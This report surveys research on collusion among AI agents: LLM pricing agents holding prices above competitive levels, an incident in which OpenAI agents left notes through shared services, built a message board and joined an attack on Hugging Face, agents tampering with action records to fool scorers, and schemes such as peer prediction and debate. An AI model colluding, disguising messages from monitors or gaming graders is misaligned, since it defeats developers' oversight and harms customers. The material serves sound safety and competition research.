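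The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. In a statistical analysis of later periods, a 10-cent cut by one agent predicted that the other's next price would be about 1 cent lower with the first prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the second. The Q-learning sellers reacted much more strongly. The GPT-4 agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price cut to start a price war, even though their rival would barely have responded.

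Fish and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Work on remedies, such as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), builds on the study.

A Q-learning seller learns its strategy from the rewards in one market, so a developer can change what it learns by changing those rewards. But GPT-4 received no reward during the experiment. Its tendency to avoid price wars came from earlier training, and nobody knows which part. Fish and colleagues point out that published research and court cases about collusion could become training data and strengthen the tendency. The Vending-Bench cartels described earlier also involved models that had finished training, but those agents could message one another.

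### Markets with different models

Lee tested whether the results depend on every seller using the same model. Four sellers competed in each market, using small, cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tried 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table shows results from the last 50 periods for seven of the 11. A run counts as settled if sellers changed prices in no more than five of those periods.

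| | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude sellers** | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| **Four Gemini sellers** | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| **Four DeepSeek sellers** | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| **Four GPT sellers** | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| **One of each** | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

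A low profit gain doesn't always mean competition. The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted far above the monopoly price, which drove customers away. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned about 13 times as much in that period. The agents had failed to learn, but their notes described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium, which reads like evidence of collusion.

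It is less clear whether the other high prices were collusive in the economists' sense. Cutting its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise a seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one period, so something has to deter undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them, which suggests the high prices lasted without much punishment. But Lee counted any undercut of at least one cent, and many seem to have been about that small. A seller that ignores a one-cent undercut might still punish a large one, which could be tested by forcing a rival to make a large undercut.

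Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in markets with one model, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models took part did seem to matter. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four, and markets that paired it with Claude or DeepSeek settled at high prices. But Gemini earned less than its partners, so a regulator looking for the seller that led prices up would find the one that profited less. In the market Gemini shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average for a gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 for a gain of 87%.

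### How much depends on the set-up

The same kind of model can collude or compete depending on how a firm deploys it. Bichler and colleagues compared two deployments in the market where the cheaper seller gets every sale. In the first, modelled on Fish and colleagues' work, the agent saw the full recent history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. In the second, it received a summary of its results every 25 periods and specified the probability of charging each price until the next update.

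Two agents with the first deployment kept prices high, while two with the second moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full price history makes it easy for agents to recognize and maintain a shared high price, while an agent given a summary mainly learns that its high prices failed to sell. The deployments differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most, but checking only the model and its prompt would miss their effect on prices. The second deployment also needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm might choose it just to save money.

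Mixed deployments could produce another pattern. An agent that saw full histories set a high price, and a rival that couldn't see its prices learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win sales, then raised it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost without settling on a shared price, so a regulator looking for matching prices could miss this pattern.

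### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's pricing experiment, mentioned earlier, tested how communication affects collusion. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and tried to maximize their own profits. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which customers each seller would serve. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

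When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public price board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker than for the explicit agreement. Matching prices can also result from competition, since sellers of identical products may all charge slightly above cost. Copies of one model might also choose the same price independently. Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were or what happened when one agent undercut the others, and both would help distinguish these explanations.

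### Whether collusion requires intent

The American Antitrust Institute (2025) notes that people use "algorithmic collusion" for several things, from software that helps firms avoid competing to agents that learn to avoid competing without instructions. Competition law generally requires an agreement, which is hard to find when no person planned the result and the agents exchanged no messages. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason and write about high prices instead. Fish and colleagues define the term broadly enough to cover any above-competitive result that learning algorithms produce without human design.

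Intent is a poor test for collusion in reward design. A Q-learning table has no intentions in any ordinary sense, but its punishments make undercutting unprofitable just as a human cartel's would. Language models write down reasons, but these can mislead. In Lee's experiment, the Claude and Gemini sellers used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in more than a fifth of their notes, while the GPT sellers almost never did, even when customers were paying more than a monopolist would charge. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shop into collusion, it replied that it would not.

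The definition at the start of this section therefore depends on what agents do and who is harmed. It includes the Q-learning sellers and excludes the Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00, who hurt themselves as well as their customers. The example above with the random seller is a borderline case. Both sellers benefit at the customers' expense, but only one adapts to the other, and neither punishes anyone. Harrington's definition excludes it, while Fish and colleagues' broad definition could include it.

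Intent may still matter when a court assigns blame, but ignorance of what the software was doing may be a poor defence. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that "the model did it" does not count as compliance with competition law. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. Results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that testing a language model this way would require the whole deployment, including the price history the agent sees and how often it sets a price.

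## Communication between training runs meant to be separate

The pricing agents shared a market by design, but a developer training a single model often starts thousands of agents that should never interact. Each works on its own task in an isolated environment and receives its own score. These runs can still be linked in two ways.

One way earlier runs can influence later ones is through the model's weights, since training updates a single set of weights that every later run uses. If an agent happens to find a trick that earns reward, training makes later agents more likely to try it, even though they have no record of the discovery.

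The other link between training runs is shared infrastructure. Environments meant to be isolated may still use the same file stores, caches and software services, so what one agent writes there can reach another. A *side channel* is anything agents can use to communicate that the designers did not provide for that purpose.

Together, these links can make a developer badly misjudge what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts. It then has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the successful agent leaves its answer where others can find it, every later attempt can succeed too, and the model will seem to have mastered the problem. This fits the earlier definition of collusion, since the agents gain reward in a way that harms the developer, but it isn't tacit because they exchange messages.

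### Notes left during training

In the cyberattack mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In an August technical report, OpenAI traced the agents' way of communicating to training.

In May, an agent in training needed a database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in a shared software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes, and over time they built a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the service, so they could post without breaking into anything.

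OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning of models from past training. In rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels even when the official collaboration tool was switched off. Often an agent wrote something for its own purposes, such as a reminder or a test of the system. Another agent found it, inferred that others were present and used the same place to collaborate, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

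OpenAI measured how often this happened during part of the training of the model that drove the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. For example, if agents communicated in 1% of runs throughout training, but the serious share of those runs rose from 2% to 30%, serious cases would become 15 times as common while the total stayed the same. A developer that tracked only the total would miss the increase in serious cases.

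These findings come from OpenAI's own review after the attack. An outside investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### The July evaluation

OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave notes. Some of these agents ran on a research model that had trained while the earlier message board existed. An evaluation doesn't update a model's weights, so they either learned to leave notes during training or worked it out anew during the evaluation.

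According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The agents mostly sought each other out when they were stuck. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer. In May, too, the first notes came from agents whose tasks depended on material they couldn't access.

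Models from another developer have done something similar. Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

### Why an agent would help a rival

Agents have an obvious reason to read each other's notes, but it is less clear why they would post anything useful, because common scoring methods seem to discourage sharing. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how it scores its agents, so the argument here is based on a common method and may not describe OpenAI's training.

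Suppose a model attempts one problem four times, each success receives a reward of 1, and training scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average.

| Successful attempts | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| **2** | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| **3** | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| **4** | 0 | – |

When an agent reads an answer and succeeds where it would have failed, its own score always rises by 0.75 and every other agent's falls by 0.25. A lone successful agent that shares its answer with all three others therefore drops from 0.75 to 0. A score of 0 doesn't make sharing less likely, but a lone successful agent that doesn't share gets 0.75, so training should favour not sharing.

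However, a reminder helps the agent that wrote it, and so does a request if another agent replies. Only the replies, which have no obvious benefit for the agent writing them, need a further explanation, and there are at least three candidates.

The first is reciprocity. Giving away an answer doesn't lower an agent's score if the reader is working on a different problem, because the reader's result counts towards another group's average. Two agents can then both gain by trading answers. In OpenAI's invented illustration of the messages it saw, an agent gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. But an agent that already has what it needs gains nothing by replying, unless it expects to need help again.

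Posting could also spread because agents that post also tend to read the board. Suppose agents that read the board succeed 50% of the time and the rest succeed 20% of the time. If 80% of the agents that post have read the board, but only 10% of those that don't post have, then agents that post succeed 44% of the time and the others 23%. Training would then reinforce posting along with reading, even though posting had no effect on the agents' scores. Biologists call the equivalent process in evolution *hitchhiking*, in which a gene spreads because it is close to a useful one on the chromosome.

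OpenAI favours a third explanation. It believes that agents learned to help each other in the team training mentioned earlier, where helping is useful, and kept doing so in settings where they were supposed to work alone.

Some of what METR saw is hard to explain by reciprocity. Certain agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, just to give the others information. An agent that crashes its own run can't receive help in return. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its test could save hundreds of others. Even with nothing to lose, the agent still had nothing to gain by helping.

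METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This fits the habit explanation best. Self-interest may also have played a part, since many of the agents were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, which would have helped all of them.

A developer could test these explanations by training one copy of a model with the collaboration tool and another without it, then giving both a shared place to write. If only the first copy answers requests, team training is the likely cause. Anderson considers that the less worrying possibility. The other is that ordinary training on hard tasks teaches agents that working together is a good way to get reward, in which case removing the team training wouldn't fix the problem.

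### How a rare habit spreads

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread in reinforcement learning. The prediction is based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts, once the model has learned by imitating examples, and how much the reward favours it.

In the simplest model of this kind, a habit's share of all runs, p, changes at a rate proportional to

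p(1 − p) × s

where s is the average reward of runs with the habit minus that of runs without it. When p is tiny, so is the change. If a habit starts in 0.1% of runs and its odds double every 100 training steps, it reaches only about 3% after 500 steps but 51% after 1,000. A developer could therefore see almost nothing for half of training. A habit that no run ever tries can't grow at all, which is why the first stray notes may have mattered so much.

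The Beam report also gives an equation for the reward itself:

dR/dt = κη × σ_R

Here R is the average reward, κη is a constant that depends on the training method, and σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within a group of attempts. In the example above, σ_R is 0.43 when one of the four attempts succeeds and 0 when all four copy the answer. The developers fitted κη on one training run. Across 318 runs, the equation's predictions for each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains.

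Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help show how much reciprocity, hitchhiking and habits from team training each contribute to posting, and each of these pressures would call for a different remedy.

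The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that uses a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 updates. If they all concern one task, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick specific to that task. If the developer spreads them over 100 tasks, only about 10 can reinforce each task-specific trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works on every task. Looking for other agents' notes could be such a strategy, since it can help with any task whose environment shares storage with other environments.

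### When agents already have a private channel

Two studies from 2026 examined what models do when researchers give or offer them a means to collude. Neither trained the models on the tasks, so both measure tendencies the models already had.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software jobs and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in each team a private channel but did not tell them to misuse it. To look for collusion in the agents' actions, they calculated how much more reward each agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If this shortfall averages 0.1 for the pair and 0.3 for the other agents, the pair has an advantage of 0.2. A language model also rated the messages from 0 to 5 for how collusive they looked.

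The table shows how many of 19 models scored higher on each measure than in a control without the private channel. In the second column, the pair had instructions to maximize its own joint reward.

| | Private channel only | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair's advantage rose** | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| **Message rating rose by at least 1** | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to, but the 11 models are weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would still rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. The chance of it rising in 15 or more is about 1%, so the effect of the instructions is much clearer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.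 In one uninstructed exchange, an agent mostly suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

Agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that didn't carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". These agents may still have wanted to collude. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they had few useful moves. In the software task, some colluding agents all picked the same attractive job and got in one another's way. A developer that checks only the actions in such cases would miss the attempt, though reading only the messages would lead it to overestimate the harm.

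Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept secret tools for colluding. The agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which players share a river and an orchard. They offered one player either a secret channel to a partner of its choice or secret strategic hints for both of them. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty. The tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

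Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The table shows the four models that the researchers accessed through the developers' services.

| | Accepted channel | Channel became active | Accepted hints | Hints became active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
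| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | – | 0% | – |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were as willing to collude as Gemini, but most of the alliances they proposed never formed because they usually chose Claude, which always refused. Counting only completed alliances would make them look far more trustworthy.

Only Claude and Qwen2.5-72B turned down the unfair offers, and their refusals were not very robust. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. Claude had also refused tools that were openly available to every player, so its original refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

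These were games, and one was about deception, so some models may have treated the secret tool as part of the play. Without an explicit instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models gave the same answers with or without the instruction.

### Messages that monitors can't read

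All of this communication used text that a person could read. Training could change that if it rewards agents for passing information and penalizes them for getting caught. Suppose a message adds 0.3 to the sender's score, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever a monitor detects one. If the monitor catches 90% of plain messages and 10% of disguised ones, a plain message changes the sender's score by −0.6 on average and a disguised one by +0.2. Training would then discourage plain messages but reinforce disguised ones if any agent ever tries them.

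Anderson warns of this effect and adds that messages could become harder to read even without a monitor. Agents that train in teams often have limited words or turns, which favours compressed messages whether or not people can follow them.

There is some experimental evidence that training can produce hidden messages. In 2025 Yohan Mathew and colleagues trained pairs of language models, one sending and one receiving, and found that badly chosen rewards could lead them to hide information in ordinary-looking text. Having another model rephrase the text did not fully prevent this. The researchers designed the experiment to bring out this behaviour, so it shows that such messages can arise but not how likely they are in a developer's normal training.

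The July incident includes no clear example of this. The messages that METR quotes are full of abbreviations and invented names but are still recognisable English. The agents did try to hide other things. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, and they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning.

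METR suggests that the agents may have been so open in their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, so they had not learned to guard against a scorer reading it. If a developer began to penalize what it found there, the same pressure that favours disguised messages could lead agents to disguise their reasoning too.

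## Rewards meant to make collusion unprofitable

A developer can try to design rewards under which agents don't gain by colluding, instead of watching for collusion. A reward is *collusion-proof* if, when all the agents behave as intended, no group of them can raise every member's reward by changing policies together. A Nash equilibrium guarantees less, because it rules out only gains by one agent acting alone. For example, if two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma over prices, low prices are a Nash equilibrium, but both sellers gain by raising prices together, so the reward isn't collusion-proof.

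The difficulty of preventing collusion depends on what the colluders can do. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) considers how many agents take part, whether they can follow different strategies, and whether they can compensate one another. If a single party controls every reviewer and collects all the rewards, no payment for reviews can prevent collusion. Training one network to play every role for the combined reward creates much the same situation.

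### Scoring graders by agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer might reward AI graders for agreeing with one another, an approach called *peer prediction*. Suppose two graders approve or reject items, half of which are good, and each grader is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Honest graders agree 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, because a grader that approves everything agrees with an honest partner only half the time. But two graders that both approve everything always agree, so they earn more than honest graders do.

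A better score subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across unrelated items

Honest graders who agree on the same item 82% of the time and across unrelated items half the time score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. Two graders that approve everything always agree in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended this scoring method to more than two verdicts with the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which counts two verdicts as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

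*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists conditions under which honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy. The graders must be alike, the tasks must look alike in advance, and the graders must not know which tasks count towards the subtraction. If they knew, one could approve every task and the other could approve only the tasks that don't count towards the subtraction. Their answers would always match on those tasks and never on the rest, so they would score 1 − 0 = 1.

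### A feature unrelated to quality

Suppose half the items contain bullet points, regardless of quality, and both graders approve exactly those items. Their verdicts on the same item always match, and their verdicts on two different items match half the time, so each scores 0.5, compared with 0.32 when both grade honestly. A grader that switches back to honest grading alone scores 0, because its verdicts are then unrelated to its partner's. If the partner grades honestly on a share h of items and follows the bullet points on the rest, a grader scores 0.32h by grading honestly and 0.5(1 − h) by following the bullet points. Training therefore favours honesty only when h is above about 61%.

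Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a scheme can't guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if it uses only the graders' reports and is designed without advance knowledge of the pattern honest reports should have. Such a scheme can't distinguish which signal the graders are reporting, so reporting an irrelevant signal with the right statistical pattern can earn as much as reporting a useful one.

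This matters for models that share training, because copies of one model may follow the same feature without communicating, while human graders would have to agree on one. The score also doesn't distinguish shared errors from accuracy. Two honest copies that are each right 90% of the time but always make the same mistakes agree on everything and score 0.5, while equally accurate independent graders score 0.32.

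### What checking costs

Checking some verdicts against known answers removes the ambiguity, and Gao and colleagues found that this works better without peer prediction. Suppose the developer checks a share p of the verdicts. Careful grading lowers a grader's reward by 0.04 per item, perhaps because the developer penalizes long reasoning, while following bullet points doesn't lower it. After subtracting chance agreement, an honest grader earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on a checked item, and a grader that follows bullet points earns 0.

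If unchecked items earn a fixed amount, a grader earns more by being honest once 0.4p exceeds 0.04, so the developer needs to check just over 10% of items, whatever the other grader does. If unchecked items earn the agreement score instead, the developer must check about 38% before two honest graders earn more than two that follow bullet points. A grader whose partner follows bullet points would switch to honesty only if the developer checked more than 60%. Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the fixed-amount scheme never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined.

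Jurca and Faltings instead reward near-unanimity. When four reviewers rate the same product, each earns its main payment only if exactly two of the other three agree with it. If all four always approve, they earn nothing, and honesty is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy. The designer must know how often good and bad products satisfy customers. If reviewers can adopt different strategies, other equilibria remain, such as some always praising and others always criticizing, but the designer can make these pay badly.

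These schemes also restrict useful cooperation. Jurca and Faltings prove that if reviewers can compare what they saw before reporting, no payment makes honesty strictly better in every case. AI graders would therefore have to work separately, even when discussing a difficult proof would help them find its mistakes. The survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) concludes that preventing all forms of collusion is probably impossible. One partial remedy is to divide reviewers into groups whose reviews affect only people outside the group, but members of different groups can still trade favours.

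### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, before and after it sees another model's answer to the same question. The model whose answer the expert saw earns

log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer)

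so an answer that doubles the probability earns log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

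The main theorem shows that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models start with the same beliefs. It doesn't cover collusion. It also doesn't cover a second signal like the bullet points, because it treats each model as having one private answer to report. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceptive model in a group of four scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored above them. With a smaller expert, honest models mostly still scored higher, even against two or three deceptive ones. The scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), where known answers are harder to find.

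### Bergemann, Koh and Morris

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines what such rewards can achieve in theory. In its model of peer scoring, each agent has a private *type*, which covers its preferences, abilities and information. The agent reports a type and receives instructions, and its reward depends partly on how well its report predicts the others' reports. If every type has different beliefs about the other agents, a large enough reward for prediction outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying while the others report honestly. The developer can then implement any plan the agents are able to carry out.

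The theorem relies on demanding assumptions. The developer must know what each type believes about the others, there must be finitely many types, and there must be no limit on rewards, including an infinite penalty for disobedience. Even then, the theorem rules out only deviations by one agent acting alone.

The paper's own example shows what two agents could gain together. Half the time, acting is right and both agents see the signal H. Otherwise, one agent chosen at random sees L and the other sees H. The human wants them to act only when both see H, but the agents always prefer to act. The reward cancels that preference and adds a multiple of this score:

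| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

Honest agents earn 2/3 on average. If both always report H, each earns 7/9 and they act every time, which is wrong in half the cases. This collusion isn't stable by itself, because either agent could earn 1 by reporting L instead. But training a single network on the agents' combined reward would favor keeping it.

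*Coupled rewards* make each agent's reward depend on the difference between the agents' actions. Suppose the right action is a number θ, which both agents know, but one agent's bias makes it want θ + 1 and the other's makes it want θ − 1. Each loses the square of the distance between its action and the number it wants. Without further reward, both take their preferred actions. If the developer also subtracts 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions from each agent's reward, they choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1 in the only equilibrium. A stronger penalty can bring both actions as close to θ as the developer likes. Bergemann and colleagues prove this for many pairs of biases, using more complicated rewards, provided that the biases point in opposite directions and the developer knows how one bias depends on the other.

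Copies of one model could easily violate that condition. If both agents want θ + 1, they will both choose it and lose no reward, because their choices match. Coupling can also penalize a useful division of labour, in which two agents should act differently.

Bergemann and colleagues also have a weak monitor choose a stronger agent's reward from a menu. If the monitor misreports the agent's bias, the reward sometimes gives the agent an incentive to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes, so the monitor does best by reporting honestly. Collusion could defeat this design too. A monitor that wants higher actions than the human does could understate the bias, and both the monitor and the agent would gain if the agent agreed to refuse the extreme action.

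### Setting models against each other

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposing sides before a judge, and one's gain is the other's loss. In prover-verifier training, one model writes solutions and another learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that models with realistic computing power must be able to reach the honest equilibrium in training. One obstacle is an argument with a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its case into smaller claims and the estimator assigns each a probability. The rewards are meant to make such flawed arguments lose.

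As with the relative rewards described earlier, no joint deviation can raise both debaters' rewards. This stops being true once anything else affects those rewards. Suppose each debater wins half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and arguing carefully lowers that by 0.1. If both stop trying, each one's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A shared bonus, such as one for satisfying the user, could also let them gain together. Similarly, a verifier rewarded for agreeing with the prover gains by passing a bad solution, while one rewarded only for matching known answers does not.

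In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind on difficult maths problems. One Gemini model played both a generator, which wrote solutions, and a critic, which argued against them. A weaker, frozen model judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

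Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with known answers as the reward. More importantly, later in training, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell with the judge alone, even as reward kept rising. The generator trained with the judge alone learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training.

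In one variation that resembles scripted collusion, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. They also deliberately weakened the judge. Training overrode the generator's instructions, and accuracy rose to about the level of ordinary debate, although the critic continued to invent errors. This result is only mildly encouraging, because the models were following a prompt and had not learned to collude for their own reward.

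The critic also found its own way to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely did so by the end, because its reward came only from the generator's losses.

Other papers report similar drawbacks. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) finds fake evidence and overconfident claims in debate transcripts, and proposes that debaters share the aim of supplying missing information. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) shows that learning can be worse when debaters compete than when they cooperate, and that small errors in the verifier's feedback can do disproportionate damage. But if cooperating debaters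 share a reward that depends on convincing a judge, they can both gain by misleading the judge.

### Measures against high prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three measures on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, in the market that Fish and colleagues used. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from profits, based on how far and for how long prices exceeded the competitive level. The last added a third seller that chose random prices around the original competitive price. The table shows results for the prompt that had produced the higher prices. On the index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

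| | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure** | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| **Warning** | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| **Expected damages** | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| **Random third seller** | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The sellers never learned the formula for damages, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed it, so the lower profits seem to have been enough to bring prices down. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because they come from seven runs of one model. Even with prices near the competitive level, the sellers might still have been able to gain by raising them together.

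The damages formula uses the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. Too low an estimate would penalize sellers for charging fair prices. Even in the experiment, sellers with the other prompt lost 1.6% of their profits to damages near the end, although their prices averaged 2.8% below the competitive level. Adding the third seller had the largest effect, but part of it was ordinary competition from an extra firm. Pushing prices below the competitive level may also be excessive.

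### Mixing models and rewarding reports

Using different models should make shared errors less likely, but it doesn't remove the incentive to collude. Lee's pricing experiment, described earlier, found no reliable reduction in collusion in markets with mixed models. The evidence for peer prediction is somewhat better. When Qiu and colleagues combined honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, weak experts still gave scores that helped separate honest answers from deceptive ones. However, mixing models from different developers doesn't rule out that they all rely on the same irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, which they can all detect.

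Another option is to reward an agent for reporting a partner's misconduct. Competition authorities do something similar when they reduce or waive penalties for the first cartel member to confess. If colluding is worth 2 to each agent, a reward of 3 makes reporting more profitable than colluding. But if the reported agent loses only 1, two agents can take turns staging misconduct and reporting it, for a combined gain of 2 each time. The reward for a report therefore mustn't exceed the penalty it triggers.

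Rewarding agents for reporting collusion could also encourage trivial or false reports. In the debate experiment, a critic rewarded only for successful accusations learned to nitpick and, with the weakened judge, to fabricate quotes. A developer would have to check reports before rewarding them. Otherwise, an agent could earn a reward by reporting harmless teamwork, such as two agents agreeing in private not to duplicate each other's work.
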